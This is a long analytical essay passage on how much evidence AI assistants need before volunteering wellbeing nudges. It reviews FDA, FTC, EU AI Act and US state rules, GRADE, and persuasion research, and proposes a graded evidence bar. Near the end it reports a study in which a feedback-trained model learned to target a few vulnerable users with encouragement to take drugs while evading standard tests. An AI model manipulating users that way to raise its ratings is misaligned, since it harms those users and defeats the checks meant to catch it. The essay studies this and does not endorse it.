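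Wellness claims include claims about relaxation, stress, sleep and self-esteem, as well as claims to improve the flow of qi, a life energy in traditional Chinese medicine. The inclusion of qi shows that the category depends little on scientific support. The FDA states that being in the category doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

The FDA lets a wellness company mention a chronic condition if the company says only that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the condition or "may help living well with" it. Experts must generally accept the link and have described it in peer-reviewed papers or official statements. For example, a company may say that software that records sleep, work and exercise may help people live well with anxiety. If the company claimed that the software treats an anxiety disorder, the software would be a medical device.

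The evidence required for a gratitude journal depends on how the company words its claim. If the company writes that the journal helps people feel good, the FDA requires no evidence. If it writes that gratitude may help people live well with depression, it needs general agreement among experts, which would be hard to find because White and colleagues' corrected estimates for depression were mostly close to zero. If it writes that the journal treats depression, it will probably have to run a clinical trial.

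Most companies choose the first option. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), most of the tens of thousands of mental health apps are sold as wellness products that the agency has never reviewed. By then it had authorised fewer than 20 digital devices for mental health, none of which used AI. The agency acknowledges that users may not know the difference between the two kinds.

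The same policy applies to AI that gives personal advice. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that turns users' data into personalised wellness recommendations. MedTech Dive reports that, according to Dexcom, the feature didn't need FDA review before launch. NICE would probably put such a feature in tier C and ask whether it works.

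### What the FDA's advisers wanted from an AI therapist

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its outside advisers on digital health how it should evaluate generative AI for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding "broadly available generative AI tools" from the discussion, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee instead discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy.

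The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the evidence advisers would want before such a chatbot went on sale: outcomes that suit the condition, participants who resemble real patients and a count of adverse events. They doubted that waiting lists were ideal control groups, and thought researchers still had to work out how engagement with the device relates to clinical outcomes. When the FDA asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription, they called for high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period.

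Few trials of wellbeing products would meet these conditions. The Flourish trial used a waiting list as its control group, lasted six weeks and had three authors with ties to the company. Flourish doesn't claim to treat depression, so its makers don't have to satisfy the committee. But waiting lists and conflicts of interest distort the results of wellness trials as much as those of medical trials.

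Several speakers at the meeting criticized the distinction between wellness and mental health products. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research think tank, argued that the two overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area in which companies market a product for one purpose and people use it for another. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, disagreed, saying existing rules deal with the main risks of wellness products. He told the committee that Ash repeatedly warns users that it can't diagnose them.

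Zuckerman and Wright make the stronger argument where users are concerned. Someone who describes an awful week may be tired or becoming depressed, and a disclaimer doesn't change which is true. But their point is mainly about safety, so it supports making sure that an assistant recognises a crisis more than requiring a clinical trial of a gratitude list.

The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that the FDA has loosened some restrictions on which digital tools count as wellness products but hasn't changed how it regulates AI tools that count as medical devices. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, according to the FDA's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the law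 firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would rate risk on two scales. One is what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and the other is how bad the consequences of an error would be. A suggestion to practise gratitude would be near the bottom of both.

Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as devices, and that the FDA seems to want no separate standard of evidence for them. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asks the FDA to exclude from the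 framework software that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI, and that consumer chatbots still fall outside its oversight. The agency also plans guidance on the clinical evidence it expects for digital mental health devices. That guidance should clarify the standard for AI therapy, but it is unlikely to affect assistants not sold as therapy.

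### Advertising claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising, including advertising for products the FDA does not regulate. A company must have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for a health claim before making it. The FTC defines this as research that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods experts in the field accept as accurate. In its 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, the FTC said this will generally mean randomised, controlled trials in humans. The research must also match the claim, so a trial of a month-long programme can't support an advertisement for a single tip.

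The FTC's case against Lumos Labs, the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games, is the most relevant to wellbeing products. The company told customers that playing for 10 to 15 minutes a few times a week would improve their performance at work and school and help protect them from cognitive decline in old age. The FTC alleged that the company didn't have the science to support these claims. In January 2016 Lumos Labs agreed to pay $2 million, and it can no longer make such claims without evidence from randomised, controlled human trials. Its customers were mostly healthy people who wanted to function better, much like the users of a wellbeing app.

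Under this rule, the gratitude megastudy could probably support an advertisement saying that writing down what you are grateful for can lift your mood for a while, but not a claim that an assistant makes its users happier with their lives. The company would need a trial of the assistant to support that claim, and the trials of general-purpose chatbots so far would count against the claim.

The rule is much harder to apply to the assistant's own words. "People who do this tend to feel happier" is a health claim, and if a company printed it in an advertisement, the FTC could ask for the evidence. In a conversation, a model writes the sentence for one person and isn't selling anything. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people in a way that affects their decisions about a product or service. A free pen-and-paper exercise hardly counts as one, unless the suggestion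 also helps keep people subscribed.

In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It did not ask whether the chatbots' advice helps users.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that supply AI systems in the EU and organisations that use them. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and when that choice causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's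 age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An assistant that openly suggests a gratitude list would meet almost none of these conditions. Even a hidden nudge would probably be legal. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people toward healthier habits, such as quitting smoking. The Commission concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because users' discomfort is temporary and the long-term benefits to their health outweigh it.

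That reasoning works for smoking because nobody doubts that quitting is good for people. With gratitude or meditation, the Commission would have to assume the benefit. But a company doesn't need to prove a benefit to escape the ban, which applies only to systems likely to do serious harm. The Act therefore protects people from being tricked into something dangerous but does little about advice that is merely useless.

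### US state laws on AI therapy and companions

Several American states passed laws on emotional uses of AI in 2025. Illinois made it illegal to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for paperwork but can't let it make therapeutic decisions by itself. The law's definition of therapy includes services that "improve" someone's mental health, which could conceivably cover a gratitude exercise. However, the law exempts self-help material that is open to the public and doesn't claim to be therapy, and an assistant's suggestion is more like that material than like therapy.

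Nevada bans companies from representing that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Utah regulates mental health chatbots, including those that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, whatever the company says. It also gives developers a legal defence if they take certain precautions, such as testing that the chatbot poses no greater risk to users than a licensed therapist would. This safety test is demanding, but developers don't have to show that the chatbot helps.

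New York's law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has similar requirements and covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A general-purpose assistant with memory arguably fits that description, although California's law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help.

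California also requires a wellbeing nudge. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Legislators didn't require evidence that the reminders work, and OpenAI hasn't published any for its own break reminder. This may be reasonable, since a reminder is only a small inconvenience to a teenager. But the requirement is a precaution, so developers shouldn't cite it as evidence that break reminders improve anyone's life.

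### GRADE

When they turn research into advice, many doctors and public health agencies, including the World Health Organization and NICE, use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of an estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. A high rating means that reviewers are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate, while a very low one means that the true effect is probably substantially different.

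Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

- risk of bias, for example when participants know which treatment they got;
- inconsistency, when studies disagree more than chance can explain;
- indirectness, when the people, the treatment or the outcome differ from those the advice is about;
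- imprecision, when the confidence interval is wide;
- publication bias.

They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when an effect is very large.

GRADE reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, so two claims about gratitude exercises can get different ratings. The evidence that a gratitude exercise improves volunteers' mood for a few minutes comes from a megastudy with over 10,000 people. Reviewers might lower its rating one level, to moderate, because participants rated themselves and could guess the purpose. The evidence that an assistant's unrequested suggestion will make a user more satisfied with her life has the same problem and is also very indirect. The people in the trials had agreed to take part, they did the exercise rather than just reading about it, and nobody measured their satisfaction months later. GRADE allows reviewers to take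 off two levels for serious indirectness, so the rating for this claim would be low or very low. Van Agteren and colleagues likewise rated the evidence on gratitude exercises as low quality.

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, which also depends on harms, costs and what people value. A panel can therefore make a conditional recommendation on low-certainty evidence, meaning that most people would probably want the treatment but many would not. A gratitude list is cheap and seems fairly safe, so a panel might well suggest it to people who want to feel happier, but would be much less likely to recommend it to everybody.

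### Evidence readiness levels

In *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy* (2020), Hans IJzerman and colleagues proposed an evidence scale designed for behavioural science. They were worried that psychologists were advising governments on the pandemic with findings that nobody had tested in anything like those conditions.

The nine evidence readiness levels are based on NASA's nine-level scale for new technology, which runs from a basic principle to equipment that has worked in space. Researchers first define the problem together with the people it affects. They then review the existing studies, check them for bias, establish cause and effect, and test the solution with different people and materials. Near the top of the scale, they run large trials in settings as close as possible to the real one. A solution reaches the highest level only after it has worked in an actual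 crisis.

Judged this way, gratitude exercises have made uneven progress. Researchers have reviewed the studies, corrected them for bias and run a large experiment in 34 countries, which is more than they have done for most happiness exercises. But no published trial has tested an unrequested suggestion from an assistant, so gratitude exercises still lack the large trial in a realistic setting. It also isn't clear that anyone has completed the first level, since the user with the awful week might say that her problem is too much work, which a gratitude list doesn't address.

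Work on the higher levels of the scale takes years, and a government in an emergency has to act before it is finished. Jay Van Bavel and many colleagues published a long list of behavioural advice early in the pandemic and later helped to check it against the evidence. In *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19* (2023), Kai Ruggeri, Van Bavel and others compared 19 of its claims with 747 pandemic studies. They found relevant evidence on 18 claims, and two teams of reviewers agreed that it supported 16 of them.

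This is a good record for advice that would have scored low on the readiness scale. It doesn't fully answer IJzerman and colleagues, since a claim can be right about the direction of an effect and still be a poor guide to its size. Some of the people who checked the claims had also made them. The researchers found no effect from messages that emphasised the benefits to the individual, which an assistant would usually emphasise when suggesting a gratitude list. The argument from urgency doesn't apply to assistants, because no emergency forces a company to suggest gratitude lists before testing them.

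### The gap for general-purpose assistants

The table shows how the main official standards would apply to an assistant that suggests a gratitude journal to a healthy user who hasn't asked for one.

| Standard | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Evidence of benefit | Treatment of the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE framework | Nobody, but NHS buyers can use it | A possible NHS purchase | Effectiveness, if guidance is personalised | Outside it, unless the NHS buys the assistant |
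| FDA device rules | Makers of medical devices | An intended medical use | Usually clinical trials, for therapy | Not a device |
| FTC advertising rule | Advertisers | A health claim | Usually randomised trials | Outside it, unless advertised |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | None | Allowed |
| Illinois therapy law | Anyone who offers therapy | Therapy without a licensed professional | None | Probably exempt |
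| California companion law | Operators of companion chatbots | A chatbot that can meet social needs | None | Allowed |

None of these rules requires evidence that the suggestion works. The two strictest American standards, the FDA's and the FTC's, depend on what a company says about its product. That made sense when products did only what their makers sold them for. But a general-purpose assistant will discuss almost anything, and its developer can describe it as a tool for work and learning while it gives millions of people advice about their lives.

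This also gives companies an incentive to stay quiet about how their models influence users. A company that tests a gratitude feature and advertises the result has to defend its evidence to the FTC, while a company that trains its model to make the same suggestion and never mentions it has no claim to defend. The second company may influence just as many people without anyone outside it knowing.

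The same gap exists for human advice, since no regulator requires a randomised trial from magazine columnists or relatives who recommend gratitude. But critics can read a columnist's published advice, while an assistant gives advice in private and can adapt it to what it knows about each user.

Regulators could narrow the gap by looking at how people use a product as well as how its maker describes it. Utah already does this when it asks what a reasonable person would believe about a chatbot. NICE similarly defines a product's intended purpose as the manufacturer's aim, and allows for how people are likely to use it. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even when companies don't market them for health.

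## How much evidence an assistant should need before it nudges

No regulator requires evidence that an assistant's suggestions work, so for now each developer decides how much evidence is enough. Some people think assistants should suggest harmless habits freely, as a friend would. Others would treat an unrequested suggestion more like a medical screening programme, which doctors shouldn't start without good trials. Distinguishing between answering a user's question and raising the subject unasked resolves much of the disagreement, but the remaining cases are hard.

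### The case for a low bar

A gratitude list takes ten minutes, and the user can ignore the suggestion to write one. If the list might help and almost certainly won't hurt, a developer that waits for a trial withholds any benefit in the meantime. People also give each other this sort of advice constantly. Nobody expects them to look up a meta-analysis before telling a sibling to get out more, and it seems odd to be stricter with an assistant, since its training data probably includes the meta-analyses.

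An assistant that decides not to nudge still affects the user. *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (Sunstein, 2016) replies to critics of nudging that people always choose within some arrangement that affects them. Every menu puts some dish first, and every website has a design. An assistant likewise has to give some reply to the user with the awful week. If it only sympathises, she may spend another hour typing, and no trial supports that response either.

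This is a good argument about defaults, because a company has to ship its break reminder switched on or off, and neither setting is neutral. The argument is weaker for conversation, because an assistant can reply without giving any advice about how to live, for example by asking about the missed deadline.

Even a brief suggestion can take up a lot of time and annoy people when many users receive it. If 100 million users get the suggestion and one in five spends ten minutes on a list, they spend about 3.3 million hours in total, which is time well spent if the list helps. Only people who follow the suggestion can benefit from the exercise, but anyone who reads it may be annoyed. If the exercise is worth 0.1 standard deviations and one user in five does it, the average benefit across all users is 0.02 standard deviations. An average annoyance of the same size, or about 0.04 points on a scale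 from 0 to 10, would cancel that benefit.

Unrequested help seems to bother people. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Unrequested help threatened their sense of competence more than help they had asked for, and the more threatened people felt, the less willing they were to accept it. In a second, preregistered experiment with 571 people, an AI that offered help and waited for an answer was not significantly less threatening than one that went ahead without asking. These were imagined situations at work, where people care about looking competent, and a tip about loneliness might hurt more or might seem kind.

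### The case for a high bar

An assistant's advice may be harder to resist than a friend's. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies of older models and found them about as persuasive as humans (g = 0.02). Newer models are much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments in which AI systems and people tried to change participants' minds by text. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

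Most of those conversations were about politics, and the researchers had told the models to persuade. Getting someone to donate once is also easier than getting her to exercise for a year. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the rate of signing real petitions by over ten percentage points, but that effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with effects on behaviour. An assistant may therefore convince a user that exercise is good for her without getting her to exercise. Even so, developers can't assume that users will ignore bad advice.

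Luettgau and colleagues found little sign in the UK advice trial that users protect themselves by being more careful when more is at stake. Even among participants with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

An assistant also gives much the same advice to everyone, so its mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose that advisers differ in how much good they do, with an average effect of 0.1 and a standard deviation (τ) of 0.2. Zero is half a standard deviation below the average, so about 31% of advisers make people worse off. If a million friends give the advice, the good and bad advisers balance out and the population gains 0.1, but if one assistant gives all of it, there is a 31% chance that the whole population ends up worse off. However, a developer that checks for mistakes can correct any it finds for everyone within days, which would be impossible with a million friends.

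The last argument comes from medicine. *Testing Treatments* (Evans, Thornton and Chalmers, 2011) quotes a 1971 article by the epidemiologists Archie Cochrane and Walter Holland. When a patient asks for help, Cochrane and Holland wrote, the doctor does the best possible and isn't to blame for gaps in medical knowledge. But a doctor who starts screening healthy people is "in a very different situation", they wrote, and should have conclusive evidence that screening helps. The book adds that even offering screening is an intervention, because people who decline may keep wondering whether they chose correctly.

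Japan began screening infants for neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, in 1985 without good trials. Doctors diagnosed over 300 babies in the first three years, and 97% of them were alive in 1990. This looked like a success, but some of these tumours disappear without treatment, and screening mostly found the slow-growing ones. Trials in Canada and Germany with about three million children found no benefit, and some children had surgery or chemotherapy they didn't need. Japan stopped screening in 2004. A company could make the same mistake with a wellbeing prompt that appears after bad weeks, because most users who see it will soon feel better anyway.

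Some doctors think this standard is too strict. In *Whither preventive medicine?* (2003), Slowey welcomed a colleague's demand for positive randomised trials before doctors urge any intervention on healthy people, but other correspondents disagreed in letters printed with his. One argued that the same rule would require governments to repeal seat belt laws until they had been tested in a randomised trial. The internist Nicholas Forbath objected that doctors who followed the rule would deprive patients of treatments that might help.

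The seat belt reply is right about seat belts, because their effect is large and the mechanism is obvious. A gratitude list's effect of 0.2 is too small for anyone to notice without a trial, so experience and common sense are poor substitutes for one. But a useless gratitude list is much less harmful than unnecessary chemotherapy. The medical comparison gives developers a reason to require more evidence when they raise the subject themselves, though perhaps not the "conclusive" evidence that Cochrane and Holland wanted.

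### Who decides what counts as better

Thaler and Sunstein argue that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein compares a good nudge to a GPS, which suggests a route to a destination the driver has chosen and doesn't punish her for ignoring it. An assistant that suggests a happiness exercise to a user who asked for one fits this description well, but one that tells a contented loner to see more people is also choosing the user's goal.

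Sunstein's critics doubt that outsiders can tell what someone would judge to be better. Whitman and Rizzo point out that people's preferences are often inconsistent, such as being patient in January and impatient in June, and that the inconsistency doesn't show which preference to respect. Guala and Mittone imagine a man who is happy eating a lot and never exercising when he is young, but is miserable about it when he is old. They don't think we can decide whether to favour his younger or his older self.

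Sunstein replies that many cases are much easier. Someone who always gets lost is glad to have a GPS, and someone who keeps forgetting a bill she means to pay is glad to get a reminder. He treats the harder cases as a reason for more research. This seems right, but it implies that trials can't settle every question. Even if a trial showed that a prompt to see friends raises average life satisfaction, a user who likes her evenings alone could still reasonably object to getting it.

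Most people don't mind most nudges. Sunstein describes a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans in which majorities in both countries accepted six of eight nudges, such as a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Fewer than half of the Americans accepted automatic enrolment as an organ donor. He suspects that people dislike nudges that exploit their inertia on moral or expensive matters. But a popular nudge can still be useless. In Policy Options, the philosopher Mark White objects that nudges have uncertain effects on people's welfare and deny them the chance to learn from bad decisions.

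AI gives this old dispute a new form, because an assistant can tailor its nudges to each person. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that AI "choice engines" could supply missing information and counteract people's biases while leaving them free to choose. It also warns that self-interested companies could use them to exploit people. *Brave New Nudge*, an essay by Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute, replies that the freedom to say no isn't enough, because the system has to decide which of a person's choices are biases and which are real preferences, and so defines what she "really" wants. She also gets less practice at judging for herself the more often she accepts its answer.

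McCord cites a study in which high school students did 48% better on practice problems with ChatGPT and 17% worse on a later exam without it. The study measured learning, and it's unclear how far the result applies to decisions about one's life. His objection applies only weakly to a gratitude list, since the user has to do the thinking. It is stronger against an assistant that guides many of a user's decisions over several years. The user might report high satisfaction throughout, so researchers would also have to test how well she decides without the assistant.

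### What the evidence would cost

A high bar would be unreasonable if nobody could meet it. The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, using the earlier formula, 15.7/d². The 15.7 is 2 × 2.8², because the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, with 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 so that four in five trials reach it. The last column assumes that only one user in five follows the suggestion.

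| Effect of the exercise (d) | People per group, if everyone does it | People per group, if one in five does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 9,800 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 39,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 157,000 |

A company with hundreds of millions of users could run any of these trials. Even the largest trial needs about 314,000 completed surveys, which means sending 6.3 million invitations if 5% of people respond. A start-up couldn't run trials this size, but it could rely on larger companies' published results for similar suggestions, or wait for its users to ask for suggestions.

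Trials of this size can also test for harm. If a prompt does nothing on average, a trial with 6,280 people per group has an 80% chance of ruling out an average harm of 0.05 or more. But the trial would probably miss rare disasters. If the prompt sends one person in 10,000 into a crisis, there is a 53% chance that none of the 6,280 people who get it will have one. Among 100 million users, the same prompt would cause about 10,000 crises. Developers therefore also need to monitor users after launch.

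One large trial in one place isn't enough if effects vary between places. The calculation for advisers also applies to a single suggestion used in different countries or products. If a suggestion has a mean effect of 0.1 and a τ of 0.2, it does harm on average in about 31% of settings. That τ is slightly above the range the gratitude megastudy found between countries. With a τ of 0.1, the share would be 16%.

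This variation is also a reason to test, because a developer can switch the suggestion off where it does harm. If the developer could measure every setting accurately, switching it off in the 31% of settings where it does harm would raise the average benefit across all settings from 0.10 to 0.14, a gain of about 40% without any change to the exercise.

### A graded bar

One way to combine these arguments is to require more evidence as the assistant takes more initiative. The scheme below is based on the arguments in this section, and no developer or regulator has adopted it. It assumes that the suggestion takes little money or effort to follow and that the user can easily stop following it.

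| What the assistant does | Evidence it should have |
|---|---|
| Answers a request | Published trials of the exercise, which it describes accurately even when they are weak |
| Volunteers a suggestion | Good trials of the exercise, plus a randomised test of the suggestion on the product's own users that rules out more than a trivial average harm |
| Persuades | Randomised tests that show a benefit some weeks later, in each of the main groups of users |
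| Optimises for an outcome | Preregistered trials of the finished model against an ordinary one, using outcomes the developer didn't train on and giving outsiders access to the results |

An assistant that makes a suggestion and gives one honest reason for it is still volunteering advice. It starts persuading when it argues with a reluctant user or keeps returning to the subject. It is then working against the user's own judgment, so it should have better grounds than the user does. A model that optimises for an outcome needs the most evidence because it may find methods its developer never thought of.

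The bar should also rise with the stakes. Suppose a suggestion has a probability p of helping by an amount B and otherwise does harm H. It is worth making if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or

p > H / (B + H).

If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, a nudge needs just over a 50% chance of helping. If the harm is nine times as large, as it might be when the advice is to leave a job or a partner, the assistant needs to be more than 90% sure. Irreversible advice has a larger possible harm because the user can't stop when things go badly. Vulnerable users also have more to lose, and the chance of helping them is less certain because most of the happiness trials excluded people like them. A large possible benefit lowers the bar. When a user may be about to kill herself, the benefit of urging her to call a crisis line is so large that an assistant shouldn't wait for a trial.

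A requested gratitude exercise easily meets the standard. If a user asks for something to lift her mood tonight, the gratitude megastudy is good evidence that a short exercise can help. If she asks how to become more satisfied with her life, the assistant can still mention gratitude, but it should add that the known effect on life satisfaction is very small. If she also says she has hardly slept or eaten for a month, a gratitude list should not be the main answer, because she may be ill.

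An unrequested prompt to see friends doesn't meet the standard yet. The evidence that social contact makes people happier is fairly good, but researchers haven't tested the effect of suggesting it. Users who spend long evenings talking to an assistant are the most likely to get the prompt, and some of them will have just lost a friend or be avoiding friends who drink too much. Before adding the prompt, the developer should run a randomised test that measures how often people see others as well as how they feel. Until then, the assistant could help with a problem the user has already raised, such as a quarrel with a sister.

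Consent changes this case. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on chatbots for patients, treats "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?" as an acceptable nudge, and telling the patient she should be walking 10,000 steps a day as a manipulative one. A reminder to see friends is closer to answering a request if the user has asked for one. For other users, *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, has a useful recommendation that systems nudge only in documented contexts that outsiders can audit, with stated objectives and thresholds. For example, a developer might write down that the prompt appears after three long personal conversations in a week and is meant to increase time spent with other people, and outsiders could then check whether it does.

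The hardest case is a model that a developer trains to raise users' life-satisfaction scores. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to earn approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, some users gave better ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect the problem. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings and backfired in others.

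The users were simulated, and they rated the model immediately. A questionnaire some weeks later would be harder to manipulate, since users would have had to live with the advice. But a rise in the average score could still hide harm to a few users, as it could in the school trials. If 98% of users gain 0.05 and 2% lose 0.5, the average still rises by 0.039. In a trial with 6,280 people per group, the 2% would be only about 126 people in each group, so the trial could reliably detect harm to them only if it was about 0.35 or larger. Detecting a harm of 0.2 would take about 19,600 people per group, and the researchers would have to know in advance which users to look at.

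The score a developer trains a model on is a poor measure of the result, because the model may have learned to raise it without improving anyone's life. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that optimising for a single proxy such as happiness can distort the flourishing it is supposed to serve, since a good life may include struggle and even suffering. Better evidence would include how much users sleep, whether their friends notice a change, and whether users still endorse the advice a year later. This evidence would go out of date when the developer retrains the model. Anderson and colleagues want providers to repeat their wellbeing evaluations after every major update and to disclose what each mode optimises for, which would both be sensible conditions for releasing such a model.

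### Telling users how much a suggestion is likely to help

An assistant needs less evidence if it claims less. A user could easily take "people who do this tend to feel happier" as a promise about her life. A more honest version would be, "On average, people feel somewhat better right after doing this. It probably won't do much for how satisfied you are with your life, and it does nothing for some people." This version is longer but still short, and most users would understand it.

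If a user wants numbers, the assistant could say how many people end up in the happier half. Assuming groups of equal size and bell-shaped scores, the gratitude megastudy's effect on positive mood would put about 57 of every 100 people who did an exercise in the happier half right afterwards, compared with 43 of those who didn't. For life satisfaction, the figures would be about 52 and 48. These figures show more clearly than "d = 0.12" how little the exercise changes for most people.

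*Reaching the last mile?* makes the same point about medicine. A chatbot may tell a patient that her medication supports her recovery, but it shouldn't say that the medication "ensures" she will never have another stroke, or invent statistics about what other patients do. Laukkonen and colleagues go further and argue that a system becomes an authority if it always seems certain, and that admitting uncertainty leaves the user responsible for the decision.

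Honest wording could make the suggestion less effective. Fewer people may try an exercise that the assistant describes as slightly helpful, and those who do may benefit less if some of the effect comes from expecting it to work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the share of users who follow the suggestion falls from 20% to 15% and the benefit for each of them from 0.2 to 0.15. The average benefit across all users would then fall by nearly half, from 0.04 to about 0.02.

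There is some reason to expect a smaller loss. Luettgau and colleagues told their participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution, and three quarters of those with a personal problem still said they had followed it. But everyone got the warning, so we can't tell from the trial how many would have followed the advice without it. A general warning is also easier to ignore than a plain statement that this exercise won't do much. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest shortening the messages would matter more. When they limited the AI to human-length messages at human speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it.

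Even if honest wording reduces the benefit, a developer shouldn't exaggerate to get it back. A user who follows an exaggerated suggestion has agreed to something other than what she is getting. She also has less reason to believe the assistant's later advice, which might be about a medical symptom or a loan. A developer could measure the trade-off by randomly showing users the confident or the honest version of the same suggestion. With about 6,000 people in each group, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 18% in the share who try the exercise. It could also ask the same people a month later whether they still trust the assistant's advice.
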